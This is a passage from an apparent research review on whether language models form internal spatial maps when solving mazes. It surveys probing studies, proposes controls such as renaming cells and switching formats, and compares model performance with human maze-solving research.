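Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, studied a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using a layout closer to a maze, a small labyrinth of 15 places arranged as a branching tree. They described it in six formats, including a tree drawn in characters, a JSON adjacency list, and lists of connections in order or shuffled. The places were numbered at random, so their names did not reveal the layout. They recorded the model's activations for each starting place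 and measured how similar those activations were to one another.

In every format, places with the same best next move had similar activations. In only two of the six formats, places with equivalent roles in the labyrinth, such as two dead ends off the same junction, also had more similar activations than other places at the same depth. This sign of the labyrinth's structure appeared when the prompt drew the tree and, to a lesser extent, when it listed the connections in order.

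The comparison with other places at the same depth is a useful control, because a drawn tree indents all of them equally. But equivalent places may still have similar surroundings in the drawing, so some of the similarity between their activations could come from the text. Halvagal and colleagues compared places only within each format, while a test of format invariance would compare the activations for the same place in two formats. They also did not edit the activations, and they used only one labyrinth with one goal.

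### A map before and after reasoning

Unlike these two models, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, reasons at length before it answers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on character grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with one token for each square. The grids ranged from open spaces to mazes without loops, and the model saw the whole grid before each move.

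The model chose the best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its accuracy, but these tests all used the same text format.

The researchers looked for a map by giving a probe an activation and the coordinates of a square, and having it predict what the square contained. They took activations from the last few tokens before the model began to reason and the last few after it finished. Before reasoning, a linear probe got 39% of the squares right on 11 by 11 grids, and a small neural network got 76%. The neural network usually found the agent and the goal but spread them over several neighbouring squares. The positions it rated most likely were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less reliable on walls, which matter most in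 a maze.

After reasoning, the neural network's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. Longer plans were easier to predict before reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider space to the next move. A simpler explanation may be that the model can draw on the reasoning it has already written, so the final tokens do not have to encode the map.

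The researchers also compared the model's moves with the maps they had decoded. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map, which they take as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map. But on open ground, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move would often be right on the decoded map. In the mazes without loops, where random moves succeed less often, 37% of the wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map.

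In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in one layer, at tokens like those the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers, either at the tokens of the grid itself or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like changing the prompt. The map the probes found may therefore have been a by-product, and the model may have taken the positions it needed from the grid itself.

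### Different features for different tasks

If a model had one map for all kinds of spatial problem, the same features should be active in each. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of puzzle, written in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models had to work out the relative position of two objects from a chain of statements, the direction someone faces after several turns, or the final position after a series of moves. They answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning first.

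In the instruction-tuned models, linear probes recovered relative and final positions with an R² between 0.24 and 0.46, but could not recover the facing direction at all. Sparse autoencoders showed that the features for different kinds of puzzle overlapped by only 12% to 18%. The three languages also shared few of the features that most influenced the answers.

An and colleagues conclude that the models' spatial representations are fragmented. Part of the low overlap could come from the method, because the researchers took the features for each kind of puzzle from the layer where its probe worked best, and these layers sometimes differed.

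The ablation results are mixed. Removing the main spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the puzzles about moves, while removing other features made almost no difference. When the researchers patched the middle layers with activations for another position, the answers shifted towards that position. This is good evidence that the model used some of the stored information.

Removing spatial features lowered accuracy on the puzzles about turns by 29%. This drop is harder to interpret, because neither model had solved more than 28% of those puzzles before the removal, and guessing at random among four directions would score 25%.

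### Readable positions and wrong answers

A model could also store the right information and still give the wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report an apparent case in Emu3, a model that handles both text and images. Emu3 was given a written description of a series of steps and turns and had to say whether they led back to the start. A linear probe on its activations predicted whether the end point was ahead of the start or behind it with 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Yet Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that it fails because it doesn't use the information it has.

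This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probe read only whether the end point was ahead or behind, not its full position, and the researchers tested it only on the 126 of 250 items where one of these was true. It also worked best at the embedding layer, where the network has done almost no processing, so it may have picked up individual words, such as "backward", instead of a position that Emu3 had worked out. Another probe read whether the end point was unusually far from the start. It is better evidence of a computed position because it worked best in late layers, but it was only 76% accurate, against 50% for guessing.

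Emu3's own score of 12% to 18% is also suspicious, because the question has only two possible answers and guessing would be right about half the time. Such a low score suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable. Emu3 scored 41.6% on the same task in another of the paper's experiments.

Llama-3-8B shows a similar pattern in the study by An and colleagues. It got at most 4% of the multiple-choice questions right, far below chance, although probes read positions from it about as well as from Qwen2.5-7B. Both models may have failed to answer in the required form, in which case their scores would be weak evidence about their use of spatial information.

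In an ablation experiment with stronger controls, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found the direction that separates text from images in a model's activations and removed it while the model worked on text alone. In Chameleon-7B, another model that handles text and images, accuracy on the navigation task fell from 42% to about 14%, while accuracy on true-or-false logic problems rose by 6 points. Removing random directions of matched strength did not produce this pattern.

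The effect is clearly specific to certain tasks, but it doesn't show that the model lost the information about its position. A model without that information should still get about half of the two-way questions right by guessing, so the removal must have affected how Chameleon answered, and perhaps also what it had stored. The direction also predicted the end position poorly when the researchers used it as a probe, so the model's answers need not depend on the information that is easiest to read from the network.

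### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether a large reasoning model stores a maze with walls in the same way when the format changes. Li and colleagues compared maze formats by looking only at the models' answers. Martorell's grid had no walls, the model that Halvagal and colleagues studied did not reason before answering, and Arghal and colleagues used only one format.

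Researchers could run the experiment on any reasoning model whose weights are public. They could give it the same mazes as adjacency lists and as character grids, train probes to read the passages from one format, and test them on the other. They could then copy the activations for a single passage from one format into the other and see whether the route changed, using activations for a different passage as a control.

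The researchers would need to probe the model before it begins to write. Once it has rewritten both versions of a maze in its usual format, the probes could find matching maps simply because the rewritten text matches. The researchers would also need to check separately that the model had read the walls correctly in both formats.

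## Controls that separate spatial knowledge from graph search

Testers can also look for a map without examining the network's internals, by changing a maze's layout or its connections while keeping the other fixed. Li and colleagues varied the format, the prompt and the number of solved examples, but they never removed the layout while keeping the same list of connections, as renaming the cells would do.

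### The example without coordinates

This is the adjacency list of the 3 by 3 example, with nine unrelated words in place of the coordinates:

```
bread <--> pepper ; copper <--> river ; anchor <--> ticket ;
violin <--> lamp ; pepper <--> cloud ; ticket <--> copper ;
violin <--> bread ; anchor <--> pepper
start lamp, goal anchor
```

Breadth-first search still finds the four-step route lamp, violin, bread, pepper, anchor, and still puts river seven steps from lamp. But the list doesn't show whether violin is north or south of lamp, or that only a wall separates lamp from river. Eight of the places could lie along a straight corridor, with lamp and river at opposite ends and cloud off to one side. Even a solver that knew the places filled a 3 by 3 grid could not recover the layout, because four different arrangements fit the list, not counting rotations and mirror images.

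Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?*, proved that a transformer too can run a shortest-path algorithm using only a list of names and links. The network's width can stay fixed, but longer searches need more layers. The proof shows that such a network is possible, but the researchers doubt that training on ordinary language produces one.

### Eight controls

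The table shows how each control should affect a model that only follows names and links and one that relies on a map of the layout.

| Control | Model that only follows names and links | Model that relies on the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the coordinates with unrelated words | Same accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Swap the coordinates among the cells at random | Same accuracy | Lower accuracy, because the names give false positions |
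| Rotate or mirror the maze | Same accuracy | Same accuracy |
| Shuffle the entries in the list | Somewhat lower accuracy, because look-ups are harder | Little change once it has built the map |
| Add a passage between cells that do not touch | Uses the passage | Questions or avoids the passage |
| Ask for directions, or for neighbours across walls | Cannot answer | Answers correctly |
| Ask for a translation into another format before the route | Misplaces cells and walls | Draws the maze correctly |
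| Teach the maze in one format and ask about it in another | Fails | Succeeds |

Real models won't fit either column perfectly. A model might use the layout as a shortcut when it is available and fall back on a search when it isn't, so unchanged accuracy after renaming would show only that the model can solve the maze without a map, not that it has none.

Rotation and random swapping are most useful together. Both reassign the same nine coordinates among the cells, but only rotation keeps connected cells next to each other. If a model's accuracy stays the same after rotation but falls after swapping, the model must be using the positions. If accuracy falls after rotation, the model probably has a bias tied to one orientation, such as moving down and to the right.

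Adding the passage (0,0) <--> (2,1) to the example cuts the route to two steps. A model with a good map might still use this passage because the list includes it, so the tester should also ask whether the list could describe a flat maze.

### Tests of renaming

Early studies changed the names in general graphs, not mazes. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) described the same graphs to Google's PaLM 62B in nine ways, with numbers or people as the nodes and different wordings for the links. When asked to list a node's neighbours without examples, the model got 54% right with a format that grouped each node's connections together, and 4% to 9% with formats that described the nodes as people and the links as relationships such as friendship. The names and the wording often changed together, so the gap doesn't show the effect of names alone. Wu and colleagues also found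 that reordering the nodes could make a model get a problem wrong that it had previously got right, but they ran this test only 30 times. Li and colleagues cite that finding in their maze paper.

Larger studies have since separated the causes. In *Lost in Serialization* (2025), Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues gave each graph ten random numberings, then sorted the links so that the order of the links would not also be random. They tested six open models on 49 kinds of graph problem. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was among the steadiest and averaged 88% with three of the four notations tested.

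Models fine-tuned on graph problems learned some clues from how the nodes were numbered. In one task, the right answer always split the nodes into low numbers and high numbers, and accuracy dropped when renumbering broke this pattern. Maze tests that always put the start at (0,0) and the goal in the opposite corner contain a similar clue.

*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) tested whether language models could tell that two lists described the same graph under different names. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B recognised between 0% and 39% of the renamed copies, depending on the prompt and format. But the models also called nearly all the other pairs different, and the researchers did not test them on two identical lists, so the models may have been biased towards answering "different". They also had to reply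 with a single label, and matching two graphs is harder than finding a route through one.

The best evidence on strong models comes from planning problems, in which a model must find a series of actions that reaches a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. The table shows how many problems each model solved before and after this change. Of the eight kinds of problem, Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is the most similar to a maze.

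| Model | All 360 problems | 45 Sokoban problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 15 → 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 14 → 11 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 15 → 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 10 → 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems without meaningful names, so it hardly depended on them, though it used many more reasoning tokens. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Sokoban from the pattern of connections alone, even with every word changed. A model could likewise work out that a renamed maze was a grid and rebuild part of its layout, which limits renaming as a control.

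The choice of replacement words can also affect accuracy. Random strings take up more tokens than short words, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to space. Misleading names are worse. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) reports that names chosen to confuse a model cut its planning success by 70% or more in the worst cases. A maze test should therefore use several sets of short, neutral words.

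Reasoning models can also find their way around places that have no layout. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), teams of three agents had to defuse bombs in rooms joined by corridors, using a map that gave only the connections. Teams running OpenAI's o4-mini scored the full 90 points on maps of up to 16 rooms, but averaged 83 points on a 53-room map and 20 points on a 100-room map. The study had no version with coordinates, so it cannot show whether a layout would have helped on the largest map.

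### Order and orientation

A drop in accuracy after shuffling is easy to misread. Herbst and colleagues point out that shuffling a list of links makes every look-up longer, whereas renaming leaves the amount of work unchanged. Shuffling hurt their fine-tuned models most, but it did much less harm when each node's neighbours stayed together in one entry, which suggests that the difficulty was finding the links.

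Orientation seems to matter little in the few tests available. Arghal and colleagues rotated and mirrored character grids without a significant effect on GPT-OSS-20B. When Yamada, Bao and colleagues rotated a square grid by 45 degrees in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy was 66%, slightly lower than on the upright grid.

### Questions that need a layout

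The main task in the study by Yamada and colleagues is nearly the opposite of the renamed maze, because the answer depends on geometry rather than on a stated link. The model reads about a walk with a different object at each new place. For example, the walk starts at an apple, then goes up to a banana, right to an orange and down to a grape. The last step goes left, and the model has to say what is there. The answer is the apple, but the text never states that this step leads back to it.

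The researchers used eight-step walks on several shapes and gave some of the same questions to 18 people. GPT-4 had to answer without explaining its reasoning. Guessing among the objects would score 12.5%.

| Shape | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 69% | 90% |
| Ring | 22% | 78% |
| Triangular grid | 20% | 58% |
| Hexagonal grid | 5% | 41% |

On the square grid, GPT-4 clearly did more than match names. It may have known about squares in particular, since tables and city blocks are common in text, or it may have added up steps along two axes, which is harder on a hexagonal grid. People also found the triangular and hexagonal grids harder, so low scores there don't prove that the model lacked any sense of space. In a separate comparison with shorter walks and the whole map given in advance, GPT-4 also did better on a square grid than on a family tree, which required no geometry.

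When the prompt listed the objects on a 3 by 3 grid row by row, the model's wrong answers were often three or six places away in the list from the right one. Those objects are in the same column as the right one, so the model had represented at least some of the vertical structure. A model that treated the grid as one long list would have confused two objects less often the further apart they were in the list.

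This type of question can be adapted to a maze by adding directions to the renamed list:

```
violin is south of lamp ; bread is east of violin ;
pepper is south of bread ; anchor is east of pepper ;
ticket is north of anchor ; copper is north of ticket ;
river is west of copper ; cloud is west of pepper
```

A model can now work out that river is one cell east of lamp, because the two steps south cancel the two steps north, and the one step west cancels one of the two steps east. Path distance cannot give this answer, since the route between them still takes seven steps. A model that wrote out this sum would show that it can use directions, but not that it had a map before it began. Asking for the answer with no written working would be a stricter test.

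Questions about direction are much easier with ordinary coordinates, because a model only has to compare two pairs of numbers. Jiang and colleagues asked several such questions separately from the route. GPT-4o solved no 10 by 10 maze in a single answer, yet it chose the right overall heading 76% of the time and the right branch at a junction 62% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. Finding the heading takes only this comparison, so getting it right is weak evidence that the model has a map of the maze. GPT-4o was right only 34% of the time about which directions were open from a cell. The models could list the open squares in a row almost perfectly, so reading the text was not the main problem.

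### The map implied by a model's routes

A tester can also collect many of a model's routes and check whether they fit a single map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with networks trained from scratch on directions for trips between Manhattan intersections. The networks gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

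However, the routes did not fit the real streets. When the researchers assembled a map from the routes of the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Random mistakes don't explain this, because true routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

One of their measures uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes and score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks 0.50. These scores depend on the probability threshold for counting a turn as allowed, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method without one.

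The faulty maps affected route-finding. Replacing 10% of turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest routes. The same change did not affect the network trained on random walks, which still completed 74% of its routes when 75% of the turns were random. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that training on wandering paths produced a clearer map than training on shortest paths.

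These networks had to learn the city from trips, whereas a language model solving a maze has the whole map in its prompt. However, Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in general language models, using a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored 0.21 on the measure of consistency.

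For the 3 by 3 maze, a tester could ask for the routes between all 36 pairs of cells in separate prompts and combine the steps. If many routes crossed the same wall, that would suggest the model has a stable but incorrect map, while errors at different walls would suggest separate mistakes.

### Moving between formats

Rodríguez Salgado replaced maze images with correct text grids, so the models didn't have to translate the images themselves. A tester could check whether a model can do this translation by asking it for the grid alone, scoring that grid against the real maze, and then giving the model its grid to solve in a new conversation. This would separate transcription errors from search errors.

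*How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) reports that models trained to write out a map of a text grid before planning could handle larger grids than those in training, while models trained on conventional chain of thought could not. Prompting models without this training with up to four examples did not produce useful maps. That limit now seems outdated, since the models in Rodríguez Salgado's tests typically wrote out grids without being asked.

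Teaching a maze in one format and asking about it in another is harder to arrange. If the adjacency list is still in the prompt, the model can convert it when asked. A stricter test would be to fine-tune a model on many routes through one large maze, written as coordinates, and then ask it to complete a character grid of the same maze with no description in the prompt.

### What nobody has tried on mazes

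No published study appears to have replaced the coordinates of a walled maze with unrelated words and compared a language model's accuracy before and after. Halvagal and colleagues numbered the places in their labyrinth at random, but they compared activations, not accuracy under different names. No maze study seems to have reported results for randomly swapped coordinates, passages between cells that do not touch, or mazes taught in one format and tested in another. Maze studies often use shuffled lists, but none appears to have directly compared them with sorted lists of the same mazes on current models.

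Most of these experiments would be easy to run, because a short program could make every version from an existing set of mazes and the correct routes would stay the same apart from the names. If Gemini-2.5-Flash still solved about 86% of 5 by 5 mazes after the renaming, its original score would be no evidence that it had used the layout. A large drop would be harder to interpret without the rotated and swapped versions, since unfamiliar names alone could have caused it.

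## Whether accuracy on mazes shows spatial understanding

Researchers who agree about a model's maze scores can still disagree about whether it understands space. Some argue that it doesn't, because its accuracy depends on how the maze is written or because it searches for a route that a person would simply see. Others take success as a sign of understanding. Studies of people solving puzzles and mazes help show where each argument is weak.

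### What is in dispute

Claims about understanding can refer to at least four different things:

- Solving the task means giving correct routes more often than guessing would.
- Having a spatial world model means having an internal representation of where things are and how they connect, which can answer different questions about the same space.
- Using that model means that the representation affects the answers, so changing it would change them.
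- Understanding space as people do means relying on the same concepts as a person, in roughly the same way.

A solver can be accurate on mazes without spatial understanding. For example, a short breadth-first search program solves any maze written as an adjacency list but has no record of where the cells are. Arghal and colleagues could read a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations but could not change its moves by editing a single layer, so the model may have a map that it doesn't use. The small networks that Spies and colleagues edited did use what they had stored, but this was a set of passages between cells and may not have included the layout. A solver can also understand a maze and still fail, like a person who loses their place halfway through.

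Researchers also define world models differently. Li and colleagues describe one as "an abstract and causal representation of task structure", and they expect a language model that has one to do equally well with equivalent formats. Martorell defines an abstract model of space as activations that contain spatial information and stay the same when the prompt or context changes. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a language model meets Martorell's definition, because neither equal nor unequal scores prove whether the activations match.

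At minimum, "spatial understanding" means having a spatial world model and using it. Understanding space as people do requires more, and some of the disagreement comes from switching between these two meanings.

### The argument from format dependence

The conclusion that Li and colleagues draw from their format gap depends on an argument like this:

1. A model with an abstract spatial representation would do about equally well on equivalent descriptions of the same maze.
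2. Language models do much better on some descriptions than on others that are equivalent.
3. Therefore, they have no abstract spatial representation.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about unequal scores holds for many models, although possible faults in the character-grid test weaken the best-known example. It doesn't hold for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solves nearly all small mazes both as images and as character grids.

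The premise that a model with a map would score equally in every format is more doubtful, because the model has to build the map first. Suppose a model finds the right route in 90% of the mazes it has read correctly, whatever the format. If it reads 95% of adjacency lists and 38% of character grids correctly, it will solve about 86% of the lists and 34% of the grids. Gemini-2.5-Flash got these scores on 5 by 5 mazes. The hypothetical model would get them even though its maps, once built, are equally good in both formats.

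Its reading would not even have to be very bad. A 5 by 5 maze has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells. A model that judged each pair correctly 97.6% of the time would get all 40 right in only 38% of mazes. (Random slips probably don't explain Gemini's actual score, since the four models' grid scores were too uniform. The example shows only that a large gap is compatible with a good map.)

### People depend on format too

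Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each one from the other. The two are computationally equivalent if the same inferences are also quick and easy to make from both. An adjacency list and a correct character grid of the same maze are informationally equivalent, but the argument from format dependence works only if they are computationally equivalent too.

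Larkin and Simon compared text, which is a single sequence of statements, with diagrams, which organise information by location. To solve a problem, a person has to search for the relevant facts, recognise that they fit a rule, and draw the inference. Searching text is slower because related facts may be far apart, whereas a diagram often puts them side by side.

Recognition also depends on how information is presented. People notice a peak in a graph at once but not in a table of the same coordinates. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters still has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters. Inference depends least on how the information is presented.

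Larkin and Simon based this on a model of problem solving and worked examples, not on timed experiments. One example describes in words an arrangement of pulleys and weights, and everyone they had seen work on it started by drawing a sketch.

The maze formats that are easier for language models would probably be harder for people, and vice versa. A shuffled adjacency list for a perfect 5 by 5 maze has 24 entries. A person who reread the whole list at each step would read 192 entries on an eight-step route, even with no wrong turns. In a drawing, they could see each cell's openings right next to it. A language model can compare a cell's name with every entry in the list at once, but it has trouble finding the square below a given one in a character grid.

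Larkin and Simon explain differences between formats by the operations a solver can perform on each. Students who have not learned to reason from physics diagrams find them largely useless. A gap in accuracy between maze formats may likewise show which operations a language model is good at, not whether it has an internal map of the maze.

The way a puzzle is presented can greatly change how hard it is for people. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon reported on versions of the Tower of Hanoi that had different stories but the same underlying positions and moves. People took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest version as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

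Some of the disguised versions were about monsters holding globes. On average, versions in which the monsters changed the sizes of the globes took about twice as long as versions in which the globes moved from one monster to another. The differences were much smaller in a later experiment, where people worked on a computer instead of thinking aloud with pencil and paper.

This comparison is only a partial defense of the models. People may find the versions unequally hard because they picture each story differently and never notice that the puzzles are the same. If so, the difference in difficulty would be a sign that they lack an abstract representation of this particular puzzle, but it wouldn't show that they cannot form abstract representations at all.

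The results for people and models also differ in kind, since Kotovsky and colleagues measured how much longer people took, whereas the models gave wrong answers. A gap in accuracy that remained even when a model had unlimited room to reason would therefore be stronger evidence against spatial understanding than a gap in the number of tokens it needed.

### A gap after correct reading

Supporters of the argument can restrict it to mazes that the model has read correctly. A tester could ask for the open neighbours of every cell in both formats, keep only the mazes where every answer was right, and compare route accuracy between the formats. A model that had built the same map from both formats should do equally well on these mazes. If it still did much better with lists, it would probably be working from the text instead of a map.

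This is the best version of the argument, but no published study appears to have tested it by comparing adjacency lists with character grids. The closest evidence compares images with text, and it suggests that errors in reading the image cause much of the gap in accuracy. Claude models solved far more mazes when they received a correct text grid instead of an image, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved after training only on reading boards.

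A remaining gap would not be conclusive either, because a model might answer separate questions about neighbours correctly but misread the same cells during a long search. People, too, go back to the original description. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, a study of people in virtual mazes, notes that in complex, unfamiliar places people tend to rely more on what they can see than on an internal map.

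### The argument from brute force

Rodríguez Salgado accepts that the best models solve most maze images but objects that they do so by writing out a long search, whereas a person "traces the path visually in seconds". On this view, high accuracy is not evidence of human-like spatial understanding.

The description of how the models solve mazes is best supported for the Claude models, whose reasoning is visible, but those models mostly failed on images. The GPT models scored highest, but their reasoning is hidden. Rodríguez Salgado infers the GPT models' method partly from their scores rising with the reasoning budget, but a different method that also needed many tokens could produce the same pattern.

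The models also used very different amounts of reasoning on the same mazes, and Rodríguez Salgado argues that human-like planning should not vary so much. GPT-5.5 at low effort used 1,096 tokens per solved maze, and Gemini 3 Flash used 15,171. These figures include the tokens used on unsolved mazes, so they are higher for a model that fails more often. The difference is still large per maze attempted, at about 1,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 and 8,000 for Gemini 3 Flash.

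MazeBench also encourages exhaustive search, because it accepts only shortest paths. A person who traced a route in a few seconds might well reach the treasure by a longer path and get no credit. Rodríguez Salgado did not time people on these mazes and lists this as future work, so the comparison with people has to rely on other studies.

### How people solve mazes

In *Finding your Way Out* (Kadner, Willkomm and colleagues, 2023), 16 people solved nine perfect mazes of 25 by 25 cells, each in two orientations. They took 89 seconds per maze on average, with individual averages ranging from 42 to 155 seconds, and one attempt took eight minutes. Mazes took longer when the route was longer and had more junctions.

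These times include moving a dot through the maze with the arrow keys, and the mazes were much larger than any in MazeBench, so the times don't disprove the claim that people could solve a 20 by 20 picture in seconds. They show that people also need more effort for longer and more branching mazes, and that the time needed for the same mazes varies greatly from person to person.

Kadner and colleagues recorded the eye movements of seven participants. The participants stopped at junctions to look around, and stopped for longer when there were more branches or the goal was further away. In mazes with more junctions, they looked less far ahead along the branches but covered about the same share of the options at each distance. The researchers suggest this reduces the load on memory. Because the participants did not follow every branch to its end, they must also have used rules of thumb to dismiss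 some. The sample was small, but the behaviour looks more like a limited search than seeing the whole route at once.

People seem to work through a path step by step even when it has no branches. In *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task*, Li, Watters and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people to find the exit of such a path and compared their eye movements with those of neural networks that had a simulated eye.

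A network trained to predict the position of an imaginary ball moving along the path moved its gaze much as people did. Its average distance from the human gaze paths was 0.75, about the same as the distance between one person's path and another's (0.76). A network trained to look at the exit as soon as possible was further from the human paths, at 0.99. The researchers conclude that people may solve such mazes by imagining something moving through them. However, people's gaze cut corners more than the first network's did.

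People also change their minds during a search. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes an experiment with an H-shaped maze in which participants looked towards one side early and sometimes switched to the other later. The researchers interpret the early look as a choice of side and the switch as reconsidering that choice.

There is also good evidence that people see part of a route without deliberate effort. In *Automatically perceiving paths through a scene*, participants had to press a button whenever a picture showed a figure at the end of a maze, next to its target. They often pressed it by mistake when the figure was close to the target along the path, but not when it was equally close in a straight line with a wall in the way. People therefore seem to perceive something like path distance even when nobody has asked them to find a route.

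Wong and Scholl, in *Spontaneous Path Tracing in Task-Irrelevant Mazes*, found that people mentally trace paths even when their only task is to compare two marks in a maze. *Peripheral vision and crowding in mental maze-solving* reports that people can judge whether a point is on the path from much further away than the length of their average eye movement.

So people see short stretches of a path at a glance but search through larger mazes. *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving* similarly concludes that solving a maze mentally usually takes several steps, except perhaps for very easy children's mazes. Rodríguez Salgado's contrast is therefore most convincing for small, simple mazes. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved few mazes other than the nearly empty ones. On large mazes, the main difference is that people search with their eyes and models search in writing.

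### Is a correct search of a correct map enough?

One argument that success on mazes shows spatial understanding is that a model has to work out where the walls are and which squares are next to each other before it can turn an image into a correct text grid. This is spatial knowledge, even if the search that follows is not. The model could also use the grid to answer other questions, such as which squares are north of the treasure or whether removing a wall would shorten the route. People who solve a hard maze with a pencil also keep part of their working on the page, and we don't usually conclude from this that they don't understand the maze.

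The opposing view is that searching a maze needs no spatial knowledge, since the same procedure would find a connection between two people in a family tree. A written grid is also not an internal representation, so a model that could answer questions about a maze only after copying out every square would not have a spatial world model in the sense defined above, although the model and its notes together might do the same job.

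The brute-force argument is a reason to doubt that models solve small mazes as people do, but it does not show that they lack a spatial world model. A model could have a good map of the maze and still need a long search to find the shortest route. Rodríguez Salgado limits the conclusion to "human-like spatial understanding" and recommends measuring strategy, efficiency and types of failure as well as accuracy.

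### The argument from success

Strong models solve new mazes with many forks far more often than guessing would allow, so they must keep track of which cells connect. Those who take this success as a sign of understanding say it is best explained by an internal map of the maze.

How strongly a correct route suggests spatial understanding depends on what the prompt already contains. A correct route from an adjacency list is the weakest evidence, because the list can be searched without knowing where the cells are. A correct route through a character grid is better evidence, since the model has to work out which squares are above and below each other. With an image, the model also has to find the rows, columns and walls. Success with all three formats, and on questions that require knowing the layout, would be better evidence still.

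A sceptic who objects that a model solving mazes from images might only be following rules for comparing positions has to predict a failure, such as worse performance on an unfamiliar layout, or a difference inside the network. Without such a prediction, the objection isn't useful, because it would apply equally to any correct behaviour, including a person's.

### Performance and competence

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem using a distinction from cognitive science. Performance is what a test measures, such as accuracy, while competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Good performance can occur without competence, and competence without good performance.

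The team, which includes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles based on simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The researchers asked three models for the resulting grid and the rule in words, and judged whether the rule used the intended concept.

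OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right when the puzzles were in text and it could use programming tools. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or depended on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours.

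Accuracy overstated the models' competence with text but understated it with images. With images, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, while Gemini got 6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, as some Claude models did with maze images.

The comparison between people and models is not quite fair, because people who saw colours could not have been misled by colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with text. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score proves human-like abstraction, and that the models' unintended rules are enough to refute it. The reply is sound, but it leaves open how much of the difference between 27% and 7% comes from the format. The human figure is also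 uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

Unlike ConceptARC, maze tests state the rules in the prompt, so a model does not have to discover them. But as with ConceptARC, accuracy can overstate a model's competence, if it solves the maze by matching names in an adjacency list, or understate it, if the model misreads an image.

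In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used 1,600 new puzzles to look for such abilities inside open models. The models had similar internal states for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. The states were organised less by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". Models can therefore form abstractions that are stable across puzzles but differ from the ones the test designers had in mind. All the puzzles used the same text format, so the result does not show whether these abstractions would hold in other formats.

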